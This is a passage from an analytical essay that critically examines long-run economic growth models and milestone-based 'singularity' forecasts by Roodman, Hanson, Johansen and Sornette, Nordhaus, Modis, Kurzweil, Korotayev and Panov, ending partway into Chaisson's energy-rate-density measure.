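Roodman's own series also depends on assumptions. He sets income at $400 a year per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, uses Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population. He acknowledges that this moves income in the wrong direction after the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but his world figure falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

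In his series, output grew 49-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 1, while population grew 42-fold and income per person by only 17 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 96 per cent of output growth up to the year 1 and 91 per cent up to 1700, but just under half since then. A hyperbola that fits output before 1700 is therefore mostly the population curve again, based on the same McEvedy and Jones estimates, and cannot count as independent evidence for acceleration.

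Some historians reject attempts to chart economic output over millennia. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* argues that output per head is the wrong measure for the ancient world and that the data to calculate it do not exist. It adds that comparing dates thousands of years apart hides the famines, wars and prosperous periods in between. The difficulty remains in newer compilations such as Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which was updated in July 2026 but starts in the year 1 and still draws on Maddison's 2010 database.

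### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), is the main attempt to describe this history as a series of steps. Hanson took De Long's series and replaced its oldest population figures with about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points. He then looked for a small number of exponential curves that together would reproduce them.

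Simply adding the curves requires four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that has no obvious meaning. Hanson preferred a formula that lets the speed of each transition vary:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a measures how readily one substitutes for the other. When a = 1, the two outputs add up. When a is very large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is larger, and when a is near zero, the change is very slow. Three modes are then enough. He lists the growth of animal brains, which is not a form of output, as a possible earlier mode.

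| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes that transition sharp. Hanson finds this plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. The fitted a is 0.094 for the change to industry, so that transition takes centuries. Its slowness explains the odd date of 2020 and why the economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, even though the new mode's doubling time was 6.3 years.

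He explains the jumps by suggesting that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The sector that grows this way then expands unnoticed inside the old economy at its own speed until it is large enough to raise total output. He suggests that organised science is the core of the industrial mode, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

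Hanson's three-mode model has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. This favours the steps, but less strongly than if both models had the same number of adjustable constants. Hanson's has eight, and a hyperbola of von Foerster's kind has three.

### Extrapolating from two transitions

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. The calculation is short:

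- Using the step from hunting to farming, 6.3 years ÷ 246 = 0.026 years, or 9 days.
- Using the step from farming to industry, 6.3 years ÷ 144 = 0.044 years, or 16 days.

The step from brain growth to hunting gives a doubling time of 15 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise", and the three numbers are close together.

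But only two of the steps are transitions between forms of economic output, and two numbers can easily be close by chance. If the logarithms of the two ratios are random draws from a normal distribution, the standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, and the upper end would mean no speed-up.

The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Hanson's sum of four curves fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but it splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time between about three weeks and four years.

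Hanson's estimate of when the next mode will arrive is weaker still. He assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Since industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. With this count, he got a future date, 2072, only by using the 16 doublings of brain size instead. Counting only the doublings that happen while a mode is dominant gave 2067 and 2075.

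Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to figures up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with what happened later. The four-curve sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which had produced the two-week forecast, predicted 22-fold growth and put the arrival of industry around 2060. Its doubling time for industry hardly changed, however, so Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

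His oldest figures are doubtful too. According to Roodman, the estimate for 2 million BC covers only the breeding population from which modern humans descend. The source for the half million figure seems to contain an arithmetical error, since its own assumptions give 9.65 million. The doubling time for the hunting era changes little even so, because De Long's original figures of 125,000 people in 1 million BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC imply about 200,000 years. But those figures can't show that growth was steady between the two dates, as a single exponential mode requires.

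The abstract of Hanson's later version says, more cautiously, that the record "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days could appear within a century.

### A curve with quickening oscillations

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who were then working in geophysics at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought one accelerating curve could account for the jumps as well. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, added waves to the hyperbolic curve:

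p(t) = A + B(t* − t)^β + C(t* − t)^β cos[ω ln(t* − t) + φ]

The first two terms are the familiar curve, which becomes infinite at t* when β is negative. The cosine term adds swings above and below that curve. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, the swings come faster as t* approaches. In their best fit to world population, the time remaining until t* shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from each peak to the next. A peak 1,000 years before t* would be followed by peaks about 370, 137, 51 and 19 years before it. Sornette had used such patterns to study material failure and stock market crashes.

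They concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. That date comes from the population data. For world output, they tried only the fixed dates 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that all three fit satisfactorily. They also fitted the logarithm of output, so in their model the logarithm itself becomes infinite, which is a far more extreme claim than hyperbolic growth.

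The population date is less stable than its margin suggests. They refitted the curve to several versions of the data, and the date moved later as they included more recent years:

| Data from the year 0 to | Estimated t* |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 |

Thirty more years of data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later, as one would expect from fitting an accelerating curve to a process that had stopped accelerating. The waves cut the typical error by about three quarters, but the formula uses seven constants to fit at most 19 data points.

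Their other economic evidence was the Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790. The best fit gave a singularity date of 2053, but a nearly identical fit gave 2046, and the five fits that met their criteria gave dates from 2007 to 2067. The best fit also forecast that the Dow would be at 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

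Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and finite size smooth it out, and that the slowdown could mean the transition had already begun. Physical systems do behave this way, but if both faster and slower growth support the theory, growth figures can't test it for many decades around the critical date.

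### Roodman's model with random shocks

Earlier fits treated the departures of history from a smooth curve as mere error. In Roodman's model a plague or an invention changes the level of output, and the new level changes all later growth. Informally,

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the pace, δ allows for decay, and B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. The φ used earlier equals 1 + B. Roodman's preferred fit, based on 35 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019, gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Growth accelerates less strongly than in Kremer's simple population model, where B is 1, but it is still hyperbolic.

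Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, and a median explosion date of 2047. He had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, gives a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side of 2047. These figures assume that the equation is right. Adding earlier prehistory, or using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, moves the median to between 2041 and 2073. The same equation fitted to population alone gives 2175.

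He justifies the equation with standard growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills double, output doubles, and if technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The economist Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration only by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

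Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, which is what one would expect from Hanson's steps. The equation does much worse when applied to income per person, and a typical simulation explodes before 6600 BC.

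### Growth since 1960

The next table compares recorded growth with the rate that Roodman's preferred constants imply, without the shocks, for the output at the start of each period. The recorded rates up to 2019 come from his data. The last row uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 projections of world economic growth, which were 3.2 per cent for 2025 and 3.1 per cent for 2026.

| Period | Recorded growth per year | Roodman's model |
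|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000s | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| 2025–2026 | about 3% (projected) | about 8% |

Growth was fastest in the 1960s and has not returned to that pace, although the economy is now about ten times larger. Those six decades without acceleration are stronger evidence against the curve than the latest two years of growth at 3 per cent. Two such years can't refute the model by themselves, because its fitted shocks would typically move annual growth by about 10 percentage points at today's output. Shocks that large are themselves a fault in the model, since annual growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 per cent from 1950 to 2019.

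Hanson's models also overestimate growth, though by less. For 2026, his three-mode version implies growth of almost 6 per cent and the four-curve sum implies 4.7 per cent. De Long's series adds about 0.7 points a year for new and better products, so these figures should be compared with growth of 3.8 per cent, which includes that allowance. The economy has not reached the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years; on the standard figures, it now takes about 23 years to double.

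### Objections and replies

Defenders of the single curve can point to earlier long pauses. Roodman notes that past slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the present one could last a century. This is possible, but the same reply could be made after any failed forecast, and those who make it must give up the claim that the curve can be used to date anything to within 16 years.

A commenter in an online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objects that the demographic transition ended the old acceleration, which explains why a model of early growth stopped working. The reply is that something else might restore the feedback. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* proposes AI that can replace human workers. More capital would then produce more output, which would pay for more capital, without a growing population. That argument may be sound,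 but it relies on a prediction about AI, and a hyperbola fitted to the past adds little to it.

The equations are sensitive to small changes. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that if output depends on capital raised to a power slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, while a power slightly above 1 sends output to infinity. Roodman uses the same fact to criticize the conventional forecast, since perfectly steady growth also needs a special assumption. Both are right about the mathematics, but the historical estimates are far too rough to show which side of 1 the modern economy is on.

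The model's prediction of infinite output is less of a problem than it seems, because Roodman interprets it as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy still accelerated for a long time but then collapsed.

Explosive growth is still possible if economic history is a series of steps rather than a single curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the modern phase has been much shorter and faster than the farming phase, whether growth accelerated continuously or a new mode emerged. If a new mode did emerge, another could follow. The steps fit the industrial revolution and the steady growth since then better than the hyperbola does, but they give no usable date for explosive growth.

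### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus used modern economic statistics rather than ancient data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he asked what those statistics should look like if computing were about to cause a sharp and lasting rise in growth. The answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, above all labour.

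*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. An elasticity above 1 means that when capital becomes cheaper, firms use so much more of it that its share of income rises. Growth then accelerates even though innovation continues at a constant pace.

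The process can still be slow. Suppose capital and labour start with equal shares of income. With an elasticity of 1.25, a thousandfold increase in effective capital per worker raises capital's share to 80 per cent, and a millionfold increase raises it to 94 per cent. If technology improved by 10 per cent a year, it would take 72 years to produce the thousandfold increase on its own.

A forum post on the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six tests.

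| Quantity | What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly, about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Falls very fast | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Approaches 100% | Rising, more than a century away |
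| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Four of the six tests fail, and the two with trends toward a singularity imply a date around or beyond 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. These tests are better evidence about the present than any fit to ancient output, because they use quantities that statisticians actually measured. The published version (Nordhaus 2021) came out before the AI investment boom that began after 2022, so the tests need repeating with newer figures.

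They would also give little warning of a jump like Hanson's. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent, for example from 3 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. In 2040 the effect is less than a tenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

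## Milestones of evolution and history

A milestone series is a list of dated turning points in cosmic, biological and human history, such as the first cells and the printing press. Researchers use it to measure how the gaps between such events shrink. It goes back much further than figures for population and output, which cover only human beings. If the gaps shrink regularly, they might follow a law of acceleration older than humanity, and the date at which they reach zero would be a singularity date.

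The best-known list of milestones comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster. He concluded in 2002 that change was about to slow down. Kurzweil soon replotted the dates and saw acceleration towards a singularity. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev fitted them with a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. Because all three used almost the same dates, their disagreement is a good test of the method.

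### From a list of dates to a rate of change

The researcher chooses the turning points, dates them, and measures the gap between each one and the next. Dividing 1 by the gap gives a rate, so a gap of 50 years means 0.02 turning points a year, or two a century. The last step is to fit a curve to the rates. This is the recent end of Modis's list, with years counted back from 2000:

| Milestone | Year | Gap to the next | Rate per century |
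|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 1461 | 314 years | 0.3 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 years | 0.8 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | 50 years | 2.0 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 years | 2.2 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | – | – |

The last entry has no rate, because the next milestone had not yet happened.

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, treated the rate as a measure of complexity. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, with importance I, then the complexity that a milestone adds is

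ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔT is the gap to the next. He defended the assumption of equal importance by arguing that a list of only the greatest events leaves little room for differences between them.

The formula oddly implies that the events around 1950 added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, simply because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of two billion. Kurzweil objected that some milestones, such as mass extinctions, reduce complexity. Modis replied that life was always more complex by the following milestone than before the catastrophe. The data can't settle this because nobody measured complexity separately from the gaps between milestones. It seems safer to describe ΔC as the rate at which listed events occur.

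### Modis's logistic curve

Modis gathered 302 dates from 13 sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The thirteenth source was his own list, which he added partly because the others had neglected the twentieth century. He then sorted the dates into time buckets that grow wider further back, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. He derived 28 "canonical" milestones from these clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

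He fitted two curves to the rates. Neither uses calendar time, because the recent milestones are too crowded for that. Both use the milestone's number in the sequence. On the exponential curve, each gap is 2.13 times shorter than the one before. The logistic version starts out the same way but reaches its highest rate at milestone 27.89, which corresponds to about 1990, and then declines. The two forecasts differ enormously:

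| Future milestone | Gap before it, exponential | Gap before it, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| Second | 6.3 years | 45 years |
| Third | 3.0 years | 69 years |
| Fourth | 1.4 years | 124 years |

The exponential gaps add up to less than 26 years, even though there are infinitely many of them, so people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". Modis considered this absurd and chose the logistic curve, which also fitted somewhat better. Since a logistic curve is symmetrical and the present is at the midpoint of his, he inferred that the Universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go.

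The better fit is weak evidence. The two curves differ noticeably only for the last few milestones, for which Modis often had a single date and, by his own account, assigned the margin of error arbitrarily. The slowdown depends mainly on the gap after 1950 being almost as long as the gap after 1900, and he had chosen most of those dates himself. A reviewer pointed him to Richard Coren's list of 13 "critical transitions". The same procedure put its peak around 1860, 130 years earlier than the peak for Modis's own list. Modis called the agreement exceptionally good, though he admitted it must be fortuitous.

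### Kurzweil's replot

For each event, Kurzweil plotted the time until the next event against how long ago the event occurred, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and he described the trend as exponential. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil concluded that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of approach, doubles every decade.

A fixed doubling time can't describe the whole list. If the rate doubled every decade, it would have been 2^100 (about 10^30) times slower a thousand years ago, and the next milestone would have taken far longer than the age of the Universe to arrive. The confusion arises because "exponential" can describe growth per milestone or growth over time. When each gap between milestones is a constant fraction of the one before, the rate rises exponentially with the number of milestones. But the gaps add up to a finite time, so the rate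 is hyperbolic in calendar time and has a finite-time singularity. Modis's exponential fit, Kurzweil's straight line and Korotayev's hyperbola are nearly the same curve, plotted in different ways.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticized Kurzweil's use of his data. Kurzweil claimed to have 15 independent sources. Modis replied that he had compiled one of the lists himself, largely from guesses, and had supplied the dates for Boyer's, so the other lists had strongly influenced both of these. Kurzweil had also counted the average of 13 earlier lists as a source. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, and one list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet.

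Modis also objected to Kurzweil's reliance on R², because a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly even though one would describe the other very poorly. This is a fair objection to correlation in general, but for a curve fitted by least squares, the greater danger is that a high R² can reflect how the researcher built the data.

Modis mainly argued that every natural growth process eventually follows an S-curve. Kurzweil thought that change had reached the "knee", where an exponential begins to look explosive. An exponential has no such point, since where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph, but Modis accepted the idea for the sake of argument. For world population, American oil production and transistors per chip, he put the knee at between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling. If the present is the knee, the rate of change can rise less than a hundredfold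 before it levels off.

This assumes that someone can find the ceiling in advance, and Modis's own work gives reason to doubt it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted S-curves to world population over two periods. The data since 1900 gave a ceiling of about 9 billion. The data since the time of Christ gave one nearly 200 times as high, 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Growth must end somewhere, which is a good objection to predictions of infinite growth, but this doesn't show that it will end soon.

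### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the 27 dates that Kurzweil had used, which leave out the Big Bang, and fitted

y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year and t* − t is the number of years until the singularity. The best fit had t* = 2029, C = 2.054 and R² = 0.9989. He had included an exponent on t* − t, but its fitted value was 1.003, close enough to 1 that he dropped it.

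The equation is easy to use if C is rounded to 2. In 1829, with 200 years left, the rate was 2/200, or one milestone per century. In the year 29, with 2,000 years left, it was one per millennium. Two billion years ago, it was one per billion years. At every date, whether the milestones are biological or technological, the next one is about half the remaining time away.

Korotayev found this regularity astonishing and took it as evidence of a law governing complexity over billions of years. But a list might produce the same curve without any such law, a possibility worth checking.

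### A perfect hyperbola from any date

Choose any date D and list events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before it, continuing to halve the distance.

| Years before D | Gap to the next event | Rate per year | Rate × years before D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1/500 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 1/250 | 2 |
| 250 | 125 | 1/125 | 2 |
| 125 | 62.5 | 1/62.5 | 2 |

The rate is always exactly 2 divided by the time remaining until the date D, which gives a perfect hyperbola with a singularity there. D could be 1700 or 2029. The curve is not evidence of what the events were or whether anything accelerated, because it requires only a habit of listing events more densely towards D.

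Korotayev's constant of 2.054 is strikingly close to 2. The comparison is legitimate because C has no units. He measured y in milestones per year and the remaining time in years, so the years cancel, and centuries would give the same number. More generally, if each event is r times closer to D than the one before, then

C = r/(r − 1)

A constant of 2.054 therefore corresponds to an r of 1.95. In the actual list, each milestone is on average about 2.1 times closer to 2029 than the one before. The constant also depends on Korotayev's choice to assign each rate to the start of its gap. Assigning it to the middle would give 1.5 rather than 2 in the constructed example. The number 2 therefore has no special significance and only reflects how densely the list is spaced.

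The R² is less impressive than it looks, for a similar reason. The dates run from ten billion years ago to 1995, and the regression uses their logarithms, so even large errors are small compared with the total range. If the fit were exact, each rate multiplied by the time left until 2029 would equal 2.05, but the actual products range from about 1.3 to 3.0. A made-up list covering a similar span of time, with each event closer to D than the one before by a random factor between 1.5 and 4, would have an R² of about 0.998.

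The singularity date depends on only a few recent events. Moving t* by 30 years changes the time remaining by less than 0.3 per cent for the invention of agriculture, but by more than a third for 1950. If C is 2.054, each of the last four gaps implies a date of its own:

| Gap | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1461 to 1775 | 2106 |
| 1775 to 1900 | 2032 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 2003 |
| 1950 to 1995 | 2042 |

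These dates also depend on how Modis grouped events. He combined nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik into one milestone around 1950. Listing the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and Sputnik in 1957 as separate milestones would give a gap of four years, which would imply a singularity in 1961.

The sorting procedure adds to the problem. If the buckets widen by a roughly constant factor going back in time and each supplies one milestone, the milestones will be spaced by roughly that factor, as in the constructed example. Modis said the widths became obvious when he plotted the dates, and the clusters may well be real. But because he merged the dates this way, the near-geometric spacing can't count as a discovery.

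The same choices affect the beginning of the series. Modis's own list puts quarks, protons, neutrons and atoms into a single entry with the Big Bang, although protons and neutrons formed within about a second and atoms only after some 380,000 years. Listing these separately would make the start of the Universe the period of fastest change. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, accept that matter developed at a slowing pace after the Big Bang, and that only life, humans and civilisation then accelerated. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also treats the slowdown and the acceleration as two patterns. Two patterns are more plausible than Modis's hypothesis of one law since the beginning, but a researcher then has to decide where the accelerating series starts.

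### Panov's list

Korotayev's best reply to the charge of selection is that somebody else compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, presented his "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow in 2003. He had 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc and the spread of global information networks in 1991. He described their dates with

t_n = t* − T/α^n

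where n is the number of the revolution, T is about 4 billion years and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the last. He found an α of 2.67 and a singularity date of 2004. Korotayev fitted his hyperbola to the same list and got 2027, with an R² of 0.9991 and a C of 1.886. Two reasonable ways of fitting one list therefore gave dates 23 years apart.

Other writers have overstated the agreement. Akop Nazaretyan, who also studies the history of the cosmos and humanity as a single process, wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and the economist Graeme Snooks had independently extrapolated the curve to about the mid-twenty-first century. According to Korotayev, Snooks had not calculated a singularity, Kurzweil had not formally extrapolated the milestones, and Panov's date was 2004.

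Korotayev checked whether the two lists were independent. None of Panov's 30 sources were among Modis's. Eighteen were Russian works, nine were translations into Russian and three were in English. Korotayev used the first Russian version of Panov's list because the later English one cited the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had used. The lists also differ for early periods. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

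But early milestones hardly affect the singularity date. From the invention of agriculture onwards, the lists are very similar:

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, about 9000 BC | Neolithic revolution, 10,000–7000 BC |
| Writing, wheel, early empires, about 2900 BC | Urban revolution, 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy, Buddha, about 440 BC | Empires and new thinkers, 800–500 BC |
| Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests, about AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages, 400–630 |
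| Renaissance, printing, 1461 | Start of the modern period, printing, 1450–1550 |
| Industrial revolution, 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | – |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, 1995 | Information globalisation, 1991 |

Eight of Modis's nine entries have a counterpart in Panov's list. The two men worked independently, but both used the standard periods of world history, which historians in Moscow and Geneva share and which get shorter towards the present. Both lists end in the 1990s, shortly before publication.

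### Hawkins and Nottale

Shorter lists have given other dates. The "mindstep equation" of Gerald Hawkins, as Sandberg quotes it, gives the years in which a fundamental change in human thinking should occur:

M_n = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4^n)

Hawkins's formula gives dates of roughly 30,600 BC, 6100 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926 for n from 0 to 4. Each gap is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. The next mindsteps would fall in 2021 and 2045. Hawkins had only five data points, and the formula has three adjustable numbers (the starting year, the size of the first gap and the ratio), so the fit is almost no evidence for the pattern.

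Laurent Nottale and his colleagues studied the main economic crises of Western civilisation and found a singularity around 2080. They used accelerating oscillations like those that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population. Choosing the main crises still requires judgement, though crises may seem more objective than turning points in thought. Records of business and trade are also much fuller for recent centuries.

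### Memory and the density of records

The AI researcher Schmidhuber noticed the same pattern in human history alone in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Over more than 40,000 years, or 2^9 lifetimes of about 80 years each, the intervals between the most notable events seem to converge to zero within a few decades. He asked whether this was just a by-product of the way people allocate memory to the past. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) returns to the idea, with a series of events each half as far as the last from a convergence point he calls Omega.

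If people give equal attention to the last 50 years, the 100 years before that and the 200 before those, and pick one great event from each period, the gaps between events will roughly double going back in time. People doing this in 1200 or 1700 would have found the same pattern, with the convergence point always close to their own time. The loss of older evidence has a similar effect, since rocks erode and documents decay.

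Sagan, one of Modis's sources, compressed the history of the Universe into a single calendar year, with months for remote ages and seconds for recent centuries. Modis noticed that for some periods Sagan seemed to have chosen events to fill each unit of time on the calendar.

The best test would be to compare lists from different centuries. If memory is responsible, later compilers should get later convergence dates, whereas if the acceleration is real, old and new lists should converge on roughly the same date. Korotayev mentions one early case, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated a singularity in 1921 by one method and in 2025 by another. The first date fits the memory explanation but the second doesn't, and a single author isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. A list built on a physical criterion, such as Robert Aunger's series of energy transitions,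 would also depend less on the compiler's habits.

None of this rules out acceleration. Life on Earth consisted of single cells for a very long time, and nothing like the industrial revolution happened in the Stone Age. But a milestone series would look much the same whether it reflected a real hyperbola, a weaker kind of acceleration or the habits of its compiler.

### The defenders' reply

Korotayev admits he once shared these doubts. He had many complaints about the selection, description and dating of the milestones, and took the calculations seriously only after two separate lists gave almost the same equation. He also argues that von Foerster's population curve has an exponent close to 1 and a singularity in 2027 too, and that population figures don't depend on anyone's choice of great events.

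This is a better argument, because population did grow hyperbolically for a long time. But the matching exponents are uninformative, because any list whose gaps shrink by a constant factor has an exponent of 1. Only the agreement between the dates could be informative, and Korotayev himself attributes much of that to coincidence.

He also offers a mechanism, in which the rate of new revolutions would be proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's theory that more people have more ideas. Calculations by Alexey Fomin show that population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The mechanism is plausible for human history, but Fomin's result follows automatically if population and the milestone rate both follow hyperbolas with the same singularity date. On such curves, when the time left before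 that date shrinks by some factor, population grows by that factor and the gaps between milestones shrink by it. The mechanism also can't explain the milestones in the billions of years before humans existed.

Korotayev does not expect a Kurzweil-style singularity. He interprets t* as a sign that acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown began in the 1970s, when population growth stopped following a hyperbolic curve. Panov began studying the slowdown in scientific and technological growth soon after he found his date. Their interpretation may be correct, but it is based on population and economic figures, and the milestones themselves show no clear slowdown. The gap after 1900 was 50 years, compared with 63 on the fitted curve, and the gap after 1950 was 45 years, compared with 38. In their overview, Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge that contributors to their 2020 book variously read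 the evidence as a coming singularity, a logistic curve or no pattern.

### Predictions since 1995

The curves can now be checked against three decades of later events. In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and says that none appeared. Korotayev's equation, continued from 1995, would put milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

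Whether those predictions failed depends on who chooses the milestones. A sympathetic observer could assign deep learning to 2012, mRNA vaccines to 2020 and AI agents to 2024. Modis would presumably reject at least the first two. Neither side set a rule in advance for what counts as a milestone, and without one a wrong curve can go unrefuted for a long time.

Modis's forecast has had mixed success. His logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early. AI emerged 28 years after the previous milestone, whereas the logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential curve predicted 13. Modis now uses 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago, and expects the next around 2050.

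For the new study he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the 128 dates came mainly from four lists. Three were reused from 2002, including one he had compiled with a colleague. ChatGPT produced the fourth, which he corrected. A chatbot trained on human writing probably reproduces the usual ways of dividing up history, so its list adds little independent evidence. He again used time bins that get wider further back in time.

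In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) fits a bell-shaped curve to these milestones with an R² of 0.980 and concludes that complexity may be at its historical peak. He calls the method approximate and leaves open whether a decline will follow. His caution is justified because the fitted curve turns down only after the data end. The last three gaps between his milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest.

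## Energy flow and density as measures of progress

A milestone list depends on what its compiler counts as a turning point. Researchers could avoid much of that judgement by measuring one physical quantity in stars, organisms and machines. The usual candidate is energy, because all three need a steady flow of it to keep working.

The Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has worked this idea out in the most detail. In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011), he rejects information and entropy as general measures of complexity because he finds their use "often narrow and qualitative". Total energy would not work either, since a galaxy uses vastly more of it than a living cell. He therefore divides energy use by mass.

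### From the Sun to human society

Energy rate density is the energy that passes through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Chaisson reports it in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these equal one watt per kilogram. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts and has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, which gives 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses 131 watts, or 1.9 watts per kilogram, which is nearly 10,000 times the Sun's value.

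The table shows his averages. The last column divides the time between one row and the next by the number of doublings.

| System | Appeared (billion years ago) | Watts per kilogram | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.00005 | – |
| Sun | 5 | 0.0002 | 3.5 billion years |
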